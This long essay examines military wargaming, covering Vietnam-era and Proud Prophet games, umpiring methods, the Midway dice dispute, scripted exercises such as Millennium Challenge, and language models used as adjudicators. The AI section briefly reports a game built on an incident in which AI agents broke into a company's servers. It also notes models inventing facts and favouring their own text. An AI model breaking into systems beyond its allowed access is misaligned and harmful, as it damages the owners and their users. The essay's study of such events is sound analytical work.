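The dates are the less impressive part of the forecast, because some of the players were predicting decisions on which they would advise. Players in the series included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and the generals Curtis LeMay and Earle Wheeler. Hanoi's response was harder to predict, and H. R. McMaster's history *Dereliction of Duty* credits regional experts with anticipating it almost exactly. Similar results in several games are also less likely to be luck than a single correct guess, though people would probably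 have forgotten the Sigma games if the bombing had worked.

The games did not change the policy, even though senior officials took part. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother, who was responsible for East Asia at the State Department, thought the conclusion "too harsh". Others could accept the result but draw a different lesson. LeMay wanted heavy bombing from the start, and a game in which Blue raised the pressure step by step gave him no reason to doubt this. The players also did not find an alternative that Washington considered acceptable. If bombing would fail and troops would be stuck for years, the remaining choice was to risk losing South Vietnam, which Johnson's advisers were trying to prevent.

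Later games had even less chance of influencing the decision. Sigma II-65, the game played by stand-ins, ran from 26 to 30 July 1965. On 28 July Johnson announced that he was raising the American force in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

### Proud Prophet

Schelling had wanted to run a superpower crisis game during the Kennedy presidency, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, opposed it. In November 1981 he took the idea to Weinberger and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, the aim was to test existing war plans, especially for the defence of NATO, under the stress of a crisis.

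More than 200 people played the resulting game in 1983, at the National War College in Washington and at bases around the world. They used real top-secret plans and played twelve simulated days over seven weeks. Weinberger and General John Vessey, who had succeeded Jones, made decisions for Blue. The game's director, Phillip Karber, visited or telephoned them each morning, and few of the other players knew that the two men were involved.

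Red mobilised under cover of a large training exercise and secretly attacked Bonn, the West German capital, with a biological weapon. When the fighting began, NATO's line held in the centre and south but gave way in the north. On the fifth day, with Soviet troops near Hamburg, Weinberger authorised 11 small nuclear artillery shells to stop the line from collapsing. Red paused, then fired nuclear shells of its own.

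For a few days both sides kept their strikes near the front, and restraint seemed possible. Then they began to use aircraft and missiles against targets further back. Within three days of the first nuclear shot they had destroyed Bonn, Hamburg and the air bases in the region. By the seventh day of nuclear war, strikes on military targets had also destroyed Paris, London and every major city in Germany and Poland. Half a billion people would have died in the explosions, and at least as many again from radiation and hunger.

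Blue had expected small strikes to bring the Soviet leaders to their senses. It used a simulated hotline to explain that its intentions were limited, but Red saw the strikes as an attack on its nation and did not believe the messages. This was the kind of discovery Schelling hoped games would produce. Blue's planners could write a clear explanation by themselves, but they needed an opposing team to learn how it would be received under attack. Frank Jones of the Army War College (not the general) also draws lessons about misperception from the game, and notes that the players reached this outcome by following doctrine (Jones, 2026).

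The rapid escalation in Proud Prophet surprised the players, including Weinberger, and their plans had assumed that they could control it. *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post on a *New York Times* article about the game, argues that such escalation should surprise nobody because nuclear weapons leave no room for subtle strategy.

Such a war would not necessarily end this way. The same post compares Proud Prophet with a more recent game of a war between the United States and China, which ended in general nuclear war in three of its 15 runs. In an interview held by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, a player in much earlier crisis games recalled expecting it to be easy to push the teams to the brink of nuclear war, but after many games hardly anything had happened at the headquarters of the American nuclear bombers. Proud Prophet gave Weinberger good reason to stop relying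 on limited strikes, but he could not learn from a single game how likely they were to fail.

Historians disagree about what the game changed. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, it made policymakers less favourable to demonstration strikes and limited nuclear war, led Vessey to spend years revising the war plans, prompted the United States to put more effort into conventional forces, and softened President Reagan's language about the Soviet Union.

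Some of the changes began before Proud Prophet, which weakens this argument. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* quotes a directive that Reagan signed in May 1982, which called for "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict". But another, from January 1983, already emphasised convincing Soviet leaders that they could gain nothing by starting a war, and Reagan announced his missile defence programme that March. He had also rehearsed a nuclear crisis before the game. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes a run-through of a simulated missile attack conference, which he attended with General Jones in November 1981, and the Ivy League exercise of 1982. In the months after the game, Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow, which gave Reagan other reasons to soften his language.

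*In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) treats American nuclear strategy from 1980 to 1991 as a single period, with no break in 1983. This is evidence against a dramatic change, but Njolstad wrote 18 years before the government declassified part of the report on the game.

Proud Prophet probably changed the minds of Weinberger and Vessey, who had made decisions in the game and then seen the plans fail. It is less clear that this affected the target lists. The National Security Archive notes that presidents and civilian officials had gradually lost authority over nuclear planning, so a defence secretary could lose faith in limited strikes while the staffs below him went on preparing them. Historians could settle much of the argument by comparing the war plans from before and after 1983, but most of those are still secret.

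## Deciding what happens: umpires, dice and models

In the invented blockade, the umpire guessed that Red's submarine would hit Blue's unguarded supply ship. Another umpire might have ruled that the torpedoes missed, and the ship would have survived even though Blue's commander had moved the escorts. Before a staff changes a plan because of such a result, it needs to know how the umpire reached it.

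*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes the usual terms for adjudication from a US Naval War College handbook. In free adjudication, umpires rely on their professional judgement. In rigid adjudication, they apply rules and data fixed beforehand. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules give a result, which the lead umpire may change. Some designers instead use a computer model or settle moves by argument, in what they call a matrix game.

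### Four methods applied to the blockade

A free umpire starts from both sides' orders, a map and what she knows about submarines. She might reason that a loaded supply ship is slow and noisy, and that Blue has nothing nearby to hunt the submarine with. She rules that the ship sinks and tells Blue that its frigates have fuel for four more days. This takes a few minutes, and it works for moves that nobody foresaw. Many umpires had turned to judgement by the 1870s, as Epstein recounts, because the tables of the early Kriegsspiel were too slow for real operations. Umpires can also use judgement where there are no reliable data. According to CIMSEC, the Naval War College brought in cyber experts to advise the umpires in a series of games about deterrence, instead of writing rules for cyber attacks.

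Free umpires tend to be inconsistent. One may decide on the first day that the coastal waters are too shallow for submarines and forget this on the third. Weuve, Perla, Markowitz and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, call this a "hand wave" and recommend that umpires write down the main assumptions behind each ruling. Umpires also have more influence than they may realise. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that they are the dominant players in a game and that it is a mistake to treat them as impartial. If an umpire is convinced that submarines always get through, Blue's plan will fail whatever the players do. Downes-Martin also warns that the common methods give unreliable results on novel problems, such as a regional nuclear conflict. A free umpire can still rule on such a problem, even with no experience to base the ruling on.

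Under rigid rules, the umpire looks up each attack in a table. The table might give a submarine a 70 per cent chance of sinking an unescorted supply ship, or 30 per cent if two frigates are guarding it. The umpire rolls a ten-sided die, and the unescorted ship sinks on a seven or less. Both sides can check the ruling, and another umpire would make the same ruling from the same roll. But a wrong figure in the table distorts every attack that uses it, and the table has no row for a move that its designers did not imagine, such as asking shipping agents to hold back their vessels.

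With dice, one freak roll can decide the game. The Royal Navy's 1921 rules did not use them. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on a naval wargaming blog, describes rules under which a fixed percentage of shells and bombs hit, and umpires could adjust a result that looked unrealistic. A semi-rigid game keeps the dice but lets the lead umpire cancel a freak roll. He can also cancel a roll because he dislikes the result, and the players may not be able to tell why he cancelled it.

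A matrix game is a better way to deal with the shipping agents. The Red player says what he wants to happen and why it should, for example because a two-day delay costs the agents little and they value Red's custom. Blue replies that idle ships cost money and that insurers will object. In a version by the wargame designer Tom Mouat, which Epstein describes, everyone present then estimates the odds independently and all reveal their figures at once, so nobody can copy the most senior person. If five people write 10, 60, 60, 70 and 80 per cent, the group uses the median, 60, which would be the same if the sceptic had written 50 instead of 10. A die roll then settles whether the agents agree, and the umpire records the spread of estimates. The main danger is that a fluent player wins the argument or that everyone shares the same mistaken belief, as five officers who have never met a shipping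 agent can.

A computer model needs a figure for every factor it includes, such as the range at which a frigate detects a submarine or the chance that a torpedo runs straight. The staff convert the players' orders into model inputs and run the attack, often thousands of times with different random numbers. The supply ship might sink in 68 per cent of runs. A model can keep track of far more ships and stocks than an umpire can, but it can't account for anything its programmers left out, and players can seldom see why it produced a result. A percentage based on 10,000 runs also looks more certain than the guesses used to calculate it.

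### Twelve missiles and one ship

Suppose Red fires twelve missiles at a Blue ship, which can survive one hit but not two. Blue has the same chance, *p*, of intercepting each missile, and the fate of one missile does not affect the others. The ship survives in two cases. Blue may intercept all twelve, which has probability *p*¹². Or it may miss exactly one, and since any of the twelve could be that one, the probability is 12 × (1 − *p*) × *p*¹¹. The chance of losing the ship is whatever remains:

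P(loss) = 1 − *p*¹² − 12(1 − *p*)*p*¹¹

| Chance of intercepting each missile | None gets through | Exactly one gets through | Two or more get through and the ship sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 91.5% |
| 0.8 | 6.9% | 20.6% | 72.5% |
| 0.9 | 28.2% | 37.7% | 34.1% |

An admiral whose plan depends on this ship would probably drop it at 0.7 and might accept the risk at 0.9. Neither figure is absurd, and trials may not settle the matter, because crews in a trial usually know that a missile is coming. If Red's officers argue for 0.7 and Blue's for 0.9, whoever picks the number has largely decided whether the plan "works" before either side moves. (Rulings on missile defence were among the things in dispute after Millennium Challenge 2002.)

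The method of adjudication can hide how much depends on this choice. Umpires who use averages would calculate 3.6 hits at 0.7 and sink the ship every time. At 0.9 they would calculate 1.2 hits, round that to one, and never sink it. Dice keep the uncertainty, but players in a single game see only one roll. A staff that ran a computer model 10,000 times at 0.9 would estimate the chance of sinking the ship to within about a percentage point of the exact figure, 34 per cent, but would still not know whether 0.9 was right.

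The assumption that each interception is independent matters just as much. If Blue's radar fails completely on three days in ten and works perfectly on the other seven, Blue still intercepts 70 per cent of missiles on average, but the ship sinks only 30 per cent of the time.

A staff can avoid some of the argument about Blue's interception rate by first calculating the rate that would give the ship an even chance of surviving. Here it is about 86 per cent. The officers can then look for evidence that the real rate is above or below that figure, which is easier than agreeing on an exact rate. If they find none, they can play the game twice, once with the ship afloat and once with it sunk.

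### The dice before Midway

The best-known dispute over a ruling concerns the Japanese navy's games before the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan planned to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), Admiral Yamamoto gathered the commanders aboard the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May, and his chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki, ran the game.

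The original account is in *Midway: The Battle that Doomed Japan*, first published in 1951, by Fuchida Mitsuo, who led the air group of the carrier *Akagi*, and Okumiya Masatake, an umpire in the game. It describes an attack by bombers from the atoll while the Japanese carriers' aircraft were away. Okumiya threw the dice, ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, and listed *Akagi* and another carrier, *Kaga*, as sunk. Ugaki cut the number of hits to three, which left *Kaga* sunk and *Akagi* slightly damaged. *Kaga* reappeared in the next part of the games, which covered the invasion of New Caledonia and Fiji. Fuchida and Okumiya add that Ugaki's side also changed the results of air combat, always in Japan's favour. A month later, American aircraft destroyed *Akagi*, *Kaga* and two more carriers.

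Ugaki had a good reason to overrule the dice, although this account makes him look like an arrogant admiral who ignored a warning. The bombers in the game were flying level, and level bombers had rarely managed to hit ships. Rubel therefore thinks the umpires were right to overturn so improbable a result, though Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, in their history *Shattered Sword* (2005), dismiss the games as "four days of scripted silliness". The battle supports Rubel's view. The Americans had more aircraft on Midway than the Japanese expected, yet these did no significant damage to the Japanese carriers, and the large B-17 bombers did not hit a single ship. Dive bombers from the American carriers did the damage. Two of the ships they hit had also been hit in the game, but by level bombers.

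Ugaki's revised ruling was also open to question. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, only one bomb hit *Akagi* in the battle, and she did not survive. In the game, at least one hit left her only slightly damaged. The umpires' assumption about how much damage a hit does was as uncertain as the number of hits, but nobody seems to have challenged it.

According to a reader's comment on *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis*, the historian Alan Zimm defends the return of *Kaga* by arguing that officers could not usefully rehearse the later invasions without their carriers. That is a fair reason to put a ship back on the board, but the staff also needed to ask whether those invasions could go ahead if Japan lost a carrier at Midway, and the reset let them avoid the question.

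Rubel thinks the serious failure came at another point in the game, when somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the attack on Midway. The planners seem to have ignored the question, because the plan relied on surprise. Rubel thinks they should at least have ordered more searches to the north-east. The naval wargaming blog objects that the planners did respond, by ordering the carrier commander, Vice Admiral Nagumo, to keep half his torpedo bombers armed against ships. Nagumo did not follow that order in the battle.

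The blog also points to a second set of games, which Parshall and Tully describe, on 25 May, the day before Nagumo was due to sail. This time two American carriers appeared, and the umpires ruled that both sank, while Japan lost one carrier and had two damaged. Nobody is known to have overturned that result, even though such losses would have upset the plans for the rest of 1942. This weakens the charge that the umpires rigged everything, but it makes the planners look worse in another way, because they accepted an unwelcome ruling and sailed anyway.

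All of this depends on thin evidence. No records of the May game survive, and Rob Doane, curator of the Naval War College Museum, calls Fuchida the only eyewitness to have written about it. Doane overlooks Okumiya, whom the book names as the umpire who threw the dice. But Okumiya and Fuchida wrote the book together, so neither independently confirms the other's account, and the blog suggests they shifted blame from Yamamoto to Ugaki. Fuchida was also unreliable about the battle. He wrote that Japanese aircraft were minutes from taking off when the dive bombers struck, but official records show that they were still in their hangars. HistoryNet notes that two generations of American historians had relied on only three sources for the Japanese side.

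Ugaki probably did reduce the hits, since the man who threw the dice told the story under his own name. His motive is much less certain. A written reason would have helped historians and might have helped the fleet. If Ugaki had noted that level bombers seldom hit moving ships, one of his officers could have asked what dive bombers would do.

### Language models as umpires

Free adjudication needs experienced umpires, and a large college can easily run short of them. The US Army War College wants a game that works for 400 students in 24 seminars. Its earlier games with strict rules had mixed results, partly because the rules took up so much attention. In the academic year 2026, a few seminars tried a simpler game in which the teachers used a language model to help with adjudication. Thomas Spahr and two colleagues at the college describe the trial in War Room (2026). (Language models can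 also act as players, which raises separate problems.)

The game, Pacific Strategy, covered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Students spent the first day on a six-month crisis, the second on two turns of a month each, and the third on 72 hours of intense fighting. In each turn, they first submitted a plan for gathering intelligence, and the teachers used the model to write a summary that revealed more of the enemy's units. Each team then briefed its plan for half an hour and handed in a map and a written concept, usually five to ten pages long.

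The teachers discussed the main results among themselves and uploaded both plans to the model, along with the scenario book, each team's private instructions and material from the college's courses. They asked it to find where the plans clashed and to recommend an outcome. They gave it no criteria, and it compared the plans on how they balanced risk against decisiveness, combined different kinds of forces, and handled allies. It produced a timeline of events and a report for the students. For major combat, the teachers decided who won and the model estimated the losses from the list of forces. After one assault, it reported that a southern landing had failed, with the loss of about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades.

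The teachers had to correct invented facts and adjust outcomes to suit their teaching aims. The government's own AI service kept freezing and losing information, so the seminars moved to commercial models, often on teachers' personal subscriptions. This worried the organisers, because even unclassified games could reveal how American officers think. Basic questions, such as how far a carrier can travel in 72 hours, also kept coming up, and the authors want an agreed set of answers next time.

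Spahr and his colleagues call the results "universally positive", but they give no measurements and did not compare the model's rulings with those of teachers working alone. Their verdict is believable for a class, because students can learn to deal with heavy losses in a landing force whether the figure is 70 per cent or 50. The difference could matter a great deal to a staff testing a real invasion plan, and nobody could have traced the 70 per cent back to a table or a calculation. The students had also used a language model to help write their plans. Epstein cites earlier research in which models favoured their own text, so a model that both drafts and judges plans may not be a neutral umpire.

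Epstein, who founded a wargaming consultancy, applies wargaming practice to AI evaluation. AI developers often need to grade work that has no single correct answer, and many use a language model as the judge. He argues that this judge is doing an umpire's job. In his comparison, a fixed scoring formula is rigid adjudication, a marking scheme the judge may adjust is semi-rigid, an overall grade is free, and several judges are a panel. He matches eleven wargaming practices to problems in AI evaluation and tests one of them, the choice of adjudication method.

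Epstein used 378 player actions from nine runs of a game about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face. Each action came from a fixed script, with a claimed chance of success and arguments for and against. The rules turned these into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the judge. In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance and rolled 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to choose its own target, set it at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

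He then ran the same judges again on the same actions. The table shows the share of outcomes that changed when the same model ruled a second time and when a different model replaced it.

| Comparison | The judge may adjust the rulebook's figure | The judge sets the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5 against itself | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against itself | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

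Epstein acknowledges that a judge that starts from a rulebook can be expected to vary less than one that starts from nothing, so the new finding is the size of the gap. With free judging, rerunning the same model changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to a competitor's model. Once he allows for each judge's inconsistency, switching models adds only about three percentage points under either method, and nine games are too few to confirm even that.

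A panel of four models changed the outcome of 40 actions compared with the rulebook, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, and someone who checked only the overall success rate would have thought that the panel and the rulebook largely agreed. No model's ruling was ever uncertain enough for Epstein to count it as "not sure", and the spread of the models' estimates, which Mouat recommends recording, did not predict which outcomes would change.

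Conclusions that drew on more rulings changed less when the game was judged again. In the original nine runs, the actors always adopted a condition on releasing future AI agents. That finding drew on 190 rulings, and it held in all nine runs under every judge except in one repeat, where it held in eight. Another finding, that a new generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work, drew on only 15 rulings. It held in between six and nine runs, and the number changed whenever Epstein ran a judge a second time. He suggests that anyone who publishes results from an AI judge should repeat the judging once and state how many rulings each conclusion depends on. A staff could do the same with its own umpires, at least for the few rulings that decided a game.

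Epstein's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and his consultancy could profit if more people adopted these methods. He used one scenario, did not record some of the models' settings, and has not yet tried the methods on ordinary AI grading. The scripted players could not react to a ruling, so he cannot say how a different ruling would have changed the rest of a game.

More importantly, he measured whether judges are consistent, not whether they are right. The rulebook was perfectly consistent but gave actions an average 74 per cent chance of success, though players had claimed only 58.5. In the example above, the added 2 turned a claimed chance of 60 per cent into a real one of 70. Epstein plans to have two human wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' decisions, which would be a first check on accuracy.

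## The control team and the script

In the invented blockade game, the umpire's ruling that Blue's supply ship has sunk leaves the frigates with fuel for four more days. The staff may also want to study a later part of the plan, such as Blue's talks with neutral governments in the third week. If play continues from the ruling, the blockade will have ended by then, so the control team has to end the game early or put the ship back.

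Controllers run the game, decide results, and play everyone above and below the players in the chain of command, according to *Wargame Pathologies*. They need wide powers to do this, which they can also use to protect a plan from the opponent who is supposed to test it.

### Four powers and their limits

Controllers manage the game's clock. In an essay appended to *Wargame Pathologies*, Rubel points out that a military game ends on a set date, unlike chess, which lasts until somebody wins. Its directors therefore nearly always skip ahead to reach the later phases, and the umpires have to assume what the players would have decided in the meantime. If control skips two weeks of the blockade and assumes that merchant ships kept arriving evenly, Red loses the chance to disrupt them during that time. Rubel warns that such a game turns into a story told by the umpires. Skipping ahead does less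 harm if both teams first write orders for the skipped period and the umpires work through them quickly.

Controllers also introduce events during the game. A protest from a neutral government, for example, puts useful pressure on the Blue commander. But an intelligence report that Blue did nothing to obtain can give away Red's plan.

Designers can hold some parts of a game fixed. They might rule out air attacks so that players concentrate on searching ships, and the findings would then apply to a war without air attacks. This is harmless unless the plan depends on what they fixed. Controllers must also stop players from doing the impossible, such as moving a frigate across an ocean overnight. But they can easily call a move unrealistic when it is only unexpected, so a controller who forbids a move should have to name the physical fact or rule it breaks.

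Finally, controllers can restore a force that Red has destroyed, as they did with a whole fleet in Millennium Challenge 2002. Suppose a staff plays ten games of a plan in which a fleet must pass through a strait and then land troops. Red sinks the fleet in six games, control restores it each time, and nine of the ten landings succeed. The staff could accurately report that the landing worked in nine games out of ten, but the whole plan worked in at most four. If a reset made no difference to the landing, the best estimate for the whole plan would be 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 per cent. Even that is probably too high, because after a reset Blue knows how Red attacks and Red has lost the advantage of surprise.

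### From free play to demonstration

The more control decides, the less the staff can claim afterwards.

| How control runs the game | What the staff can claim |
|---|---|
| Free play: each side may do anything its real counterpart could do, and the outcome is open | This Red team did, or did not, find a way to defeat the plan |
| Limited play: control rules out certain moves before the start | The same, but only for an enemy who does not make those moves |
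| Play with resets: control restores lost forces between phases | How each phase went from its starting situation, but not whether the whole plan works |
| Partly scripted play: control overrules moves to reach situations it has chosen | How well the staff coped with those situations |
| Demonstration: control also fixes the outcome | The participants understand the plan and can carry out its steps if the enemy lets them |

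A game can become more scripted during play. The organisers may start with free play, run short of time on the second day and begin to overrule Red, but still describe the event as free play in their report.

A demonstration is acceptable when people recognise it as one. Rubel accepts that sponsors may use a game to demonstrate a concept or win support for it, provided they do so fairly. He objects when a sponsor settles the plans and results beforehand, invites hand-picked participants to discuss them, and calls the discussion a wargame.

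Even a heavily scripted game can expose flaws. If the control team favours Blue, a Blue victory means little, but a failure is more serious because it happened despite that help. If two headquarters cannot agree on who commands the reserve even when Red is forbidden to attack, they are unlikely to do better in combat.

### Unified Vision 2001

In May 2001 US Joint Forces Command (JFCOM), a now-closed headquarters that developed new ways of fighting, ran an exercise called Unified Vision 2001 with two other commands. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led Red, a landlocked regional power. JFCOM wanted to try out "effects-based operations", in which planners choose attacks for their effect on the enemy's behaviour, not just for the damage they do.

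Red had 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. Zenko (2015) recounts in *Millennium Challenge* that the control team told Van Riper at a crucial point that the United States had destroyed all 21, although the Blue commander had never known where they were. Control had assumed that future American sensors could find them. JFCOM then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its concepts.

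Control could have had a good reason for removing the missiles, such as wanting to learn how a war would go without them. A staff could then report what Blue might achieve if its sensors could find buried missiles. But JFCOM could not use the exercise as evidence that Blue would find them, because control had decided that it would.

The assumption was also more generous than it looks. If Blue had a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each missile, and each attempt was independent, it would destroy all 21 only about 11 per cent of the time. To have an even chance of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of almost 97 per cent per missile. A sensor that worked equally well against every site would improve these odds, but someone would still have to show that such a sensor existed.

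JFCOM officials were proud of the exercise. Garamone (2002), in *Pre-9-11 Exercise Forecasted First War of 21st Century*, quotes Dave Ozolek, an assistant director in its experimentation branch, who said Nostradamus could not have come closer to the first battle of the next war. He meant the scenario, in which a major threat from the Middle East required forces to deploy across the world. A realistic scenario is useful, but it does not help anyone find buried missiles. Zenko gives Van Riper's side of the missile story, and Van Riper was already sceptical of the technology JFCOM was promoting. When he complained about the report to Congress, he was promised free play the following year.

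### A catalogue of failures

Many games go wrong without anyone overruling Red. *Wargame Pathologies* divides a game into ten elements and lists the ways each can fail. The table gives some of these failures, with an invented example from the blockade for each element.

| Element | What can go wrong | In the blockade game |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The sponsor asks for something that no game can supply, or the design allows only one outcome | The navy wants the exact probability of success |
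| Scenario | It ends before players' decisions have had their effects | Play stops before any frigate needs fuel |
| Database | The figures are wrong, or players do not trust them | Search times come from calm weather |
| Models | Staff use a model for something it was not built to do | A rough table of ship movements settles a submarine attack |
| Rules | They do not cover what players try | No rule deals with shipping agents |
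| Infrastructure | Stand-in equipment works better than the real thing | Ships never lose contact, because the players share a network |
| Participants | Players do not suit their roles, controllers have a second job, or observers inhibit play | Blue hesitates to let ships through while an admiral watches |
| Analysis | The report announces that the game validated the plan | Nobody records why Blue moved its escorts |
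| Culture and environment | Players will not go against the habits of their service | Blue refuses to ask the coastguard for search parties |
| Audience | Players hold back because of who will read the report | Nobody mentions that an ally might break the blockade |

Rubel gives an example of a faulty model from a large game between war colleges. Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results, and the staff found that the computer program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. That part of the program dated from before aircraft carried infrared imaging and pilots had night-vision goggles, and nobody had updated it. The error hurt Blue, so a mistake in a game does not always favour the sponsor.

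In another game, commanders shared an electronic map of the battlefield without knowing that a single symbol could stand for several Red units. When Blue destroyed some of these units, the overworked umpires reported it by text chat but left the map unchanged, and Blue's commanders decided that they could not trust the map at all. An analyst studying whether commanders trust shared maps would have been measuring the umpires' workload instead.

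Another problem in the catalogue is that controllers who play Red can forget they work for control and try to win instead of helping to run the game. A sponsor who wants a plan tested has the opposite problem, because a Red team that takes orders from control cannot play freely. Organisers need to decide which kind of Red team they want before the game starts.

The authors define a healthy game as one that meets its objectives, which may include winning support for a doctrine. A healthy game could therefore leave people believing in a bad plan, and the authors acknowledge that one can do harm. They compiled their list of failures from their own experience and from theories of game design, so it is a good guide to what to check but cannot show how often each failure occurs.

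### Why people interfere

Seventeen experienced wargamers met in October 2017 under the auspices of MORS, an American society for military operations research. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) explains that half of them listed the marks of a good game while the other half worked out how to design one to deceive a decision-maker. They thought the opposite of a useful game was one that looks valid and leads an intelligent person into a bad decision. A merely clumsy game is less dangerous because people are more likely to ignore it.

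People can bias a wargame at every stage. A designer can leave out the rivals to a favoured weapon, for example by excluding electronic warfare from a game about missiles. A sponsor can lead the Blue team or pick players who have a stake in the result. The control team can appoint advocates of the concept being tested as umpires. Whoever writes the report can omit the awkward parts, and the decision-maker may see nothing before the final briefing.

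Players cheat too. In one paper, Downes-Martin recalls two officers from the same branch of the service who sat on opposite teams and secretly swapped information to steer their commanders towards a result that suited their branch. In a later talk, *How an Opponent Wargames Matters*, he calls this kind of manoeuvring the "outer game", in which sponsors, designers and senior officers try to influence the real decision through how the game is designed, played and reported. He speculates that the outer game probably matters more than the one on the table.

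A sponsor often has a strong interest in the result, because the plan may be the sponsor's own and a promotion or budget may depend on it. Downes-Martin and colleagues borrow three risk factors from a study of scientific fraud, which found that the perpetrators nearly always thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected results to be exactly repeatable. Many wargames meet all three conditions, including many honest ones, so the conditions are a reason to check a game but, as the group acknowledges, not evidence of fraud.

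Much interference is well meant. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes a retired three-star officer who redesigned a game while leading one of its teams. In another major game, a senior leader and an officer from the sponsor's staff insisted on changes halfway through, over the director's objections. As a result, the analysts lost information the sponsor needed and could not compare play before and after the changes. Staff can also misreport what their sponsor wants. Downes-Martin once refused to start work until he had met a sponsor in person, and the sponsor then flatly contradicted what his staff had given as his main objective.

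Troops who are waiting to take part add to the pressure. In Millennium Challenge 2002, according to Zenko, paratroopers and marines had interrupted their normal training and were available for a landing only within a 36-hour window. A control team finds it much harder to tell waiting troops that the enemy has already won than to tell a few officers around a map.

Sponsors can also choose who checks the results. JFCOM had tried three of its concepts in smaller events before 2002. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) says that independent analysts found problems so serious that they recommended scrapping all three. It says JFCOM then replaced the analysts with its own people, who gave more favorable answers. Anderson was on the Red team in 2002, so he is not a neutral witness. Even so, a sponsor who can replace the analysts has too much control over the findings.

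### Is scripting justified?

The best argument for scripting comes from training. A flying instructor switches off an engine in the simulator because a student who had to wait for a random failure might never practise one. Similarly, a hospital staff needs to rehearse handling a flood of casualties even if Blue's plan would have prevented it. In an essay for Downes-Martin and colleagues, John Hanley explains that using games strictly for training presumes that the right answers are already known. They are known for engine failures, but not for a staff still trying to find out whether its plan is right. A scripted game may only make that staff better at carrying out a bad plan.

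Scripting also lets players reach every phase of the plan. If the game ends when Red wins on the fourth day, nobody examines the rest of the plan, which may have its own flaws. Rubel would let some games stop early and schedule others to continue from the same point, or spread the objectives over a year of games. Designers often divide a game into separate scenes instead, but he finds that these usually turn into mere discussion. A reset is a reasonable compromise when there will be no second game, but the staff should still report the first defeat.

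Cost is a weaker argument for overruling Red. Organisers cannot easily keep thousands of troops waiting, but they can keep to the timetable without overruling Red if they play the contest between Blue and Red on maps some weeks before the troops arrive. If Red sinks the fleet on the map, the troops can still practise landing, and the staff will still learn how long it takes to unload a ship.

### Safeguards and how to audit them

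The simplest safeguard is to write down the claims before play. The blockade's sponsor might write that the plan is in trouble if more than ten merchant ships are waiting at the end of any day. He should also list the conclusions he hopes to draw and, for each, a result that would count against it. If JFCOM's staff had listed "Blue can destroy buried missiles", the obvious contrary result would have been Blue failing to find them, and the staff could have seen that control's assumption made this impossible.

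During play, somebody should log every intervention, including who ordered it, why, and what would have happened without it. An entry for the blockade might read: "Day 4. Control restores the supply ship at the sponsor's request so that Blue can play the talks. Without this, the blockade ends on day 8." Downes-Martin wants the game director to record in the final report who demanded each change and how it probably affected the results. The report should also separate the results before each reset from those after it.

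The person keeping the log should not work for the sponsor. In his paper on deception, Downes-Martin points out that a careful deceiver would write innocent-looking design notes and, if anyone became suspicious, blame overenthusiastic players. Downes-Martin and colleagues therefore recommend independent monitors, an outside archive that records changes to the data, and a review board with the power to reject a design. Downes-Martin also wants outside experts on the board and warns that sister organisations may simply approve each other's games. A gaming centre that depends on the sponsor for its funds will also find it hard to refuse the sponsor's requests.

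The group also suggests that sponsors play on the Red team and never on Blue or as umpires. This is clever because a sponsor on Red can take pride in finding the plan's weaknesses. But a sponsor who wants the plan to survive could also hold Red back, so somebody else should lead the team.

Red should write its own report, as Van Riper did after Millennium Challenge in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002). He calculated that Blue had fired 67 more interceptor missiles than it could have had, and wrote that nobody should draw any conclusions from the apparent success of Blue's missile defence. A Red leader may also exaggerate, especially after losing an argument with control, so readers need both reports and the log.

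All this takes time and money, and a small game does not need a review board. Rubel wanted the Pentagon or Congress to appoint a "wargaming inspector general" for major games. He doubted that anyone could stop sponsors from controlling results while large contracts and careers were at stake.

An auditor can then trace each claim in the final report back to the rulings and interventions behind it. Suppose the blockade report makes three claims. The first is that Blue can search only 20 ships a day even after it reassigns the escorts, which anyone can confirm by arithmetic. The second is that Blue can sustain the blockade for three weeks. The auditor strikes this out because Blue lasted that long only after control restored the supply ship. The third is that Blue handled the talks well. The auditor can keep the third if the report adds that a real blockade would have ended about a week before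 the talks.

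## Millennium Challenge 2002: what was played, what was overruled and what was claimed

An outsider can carry out much of this audit on Millennium Challenge 2002 because both sides of the dispute left detailed accounts. JFCOM had promised Van Riper, who led Red, free play in the exercise. He completed *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* on 12 August 2002, three days before the exercise ended. General Buck Kernan, who commanded JFCOM, answered the criticism at the Pentagon on 17 September. JFCOM also wrote a 752-page final report, which the public did not see for about ten years.

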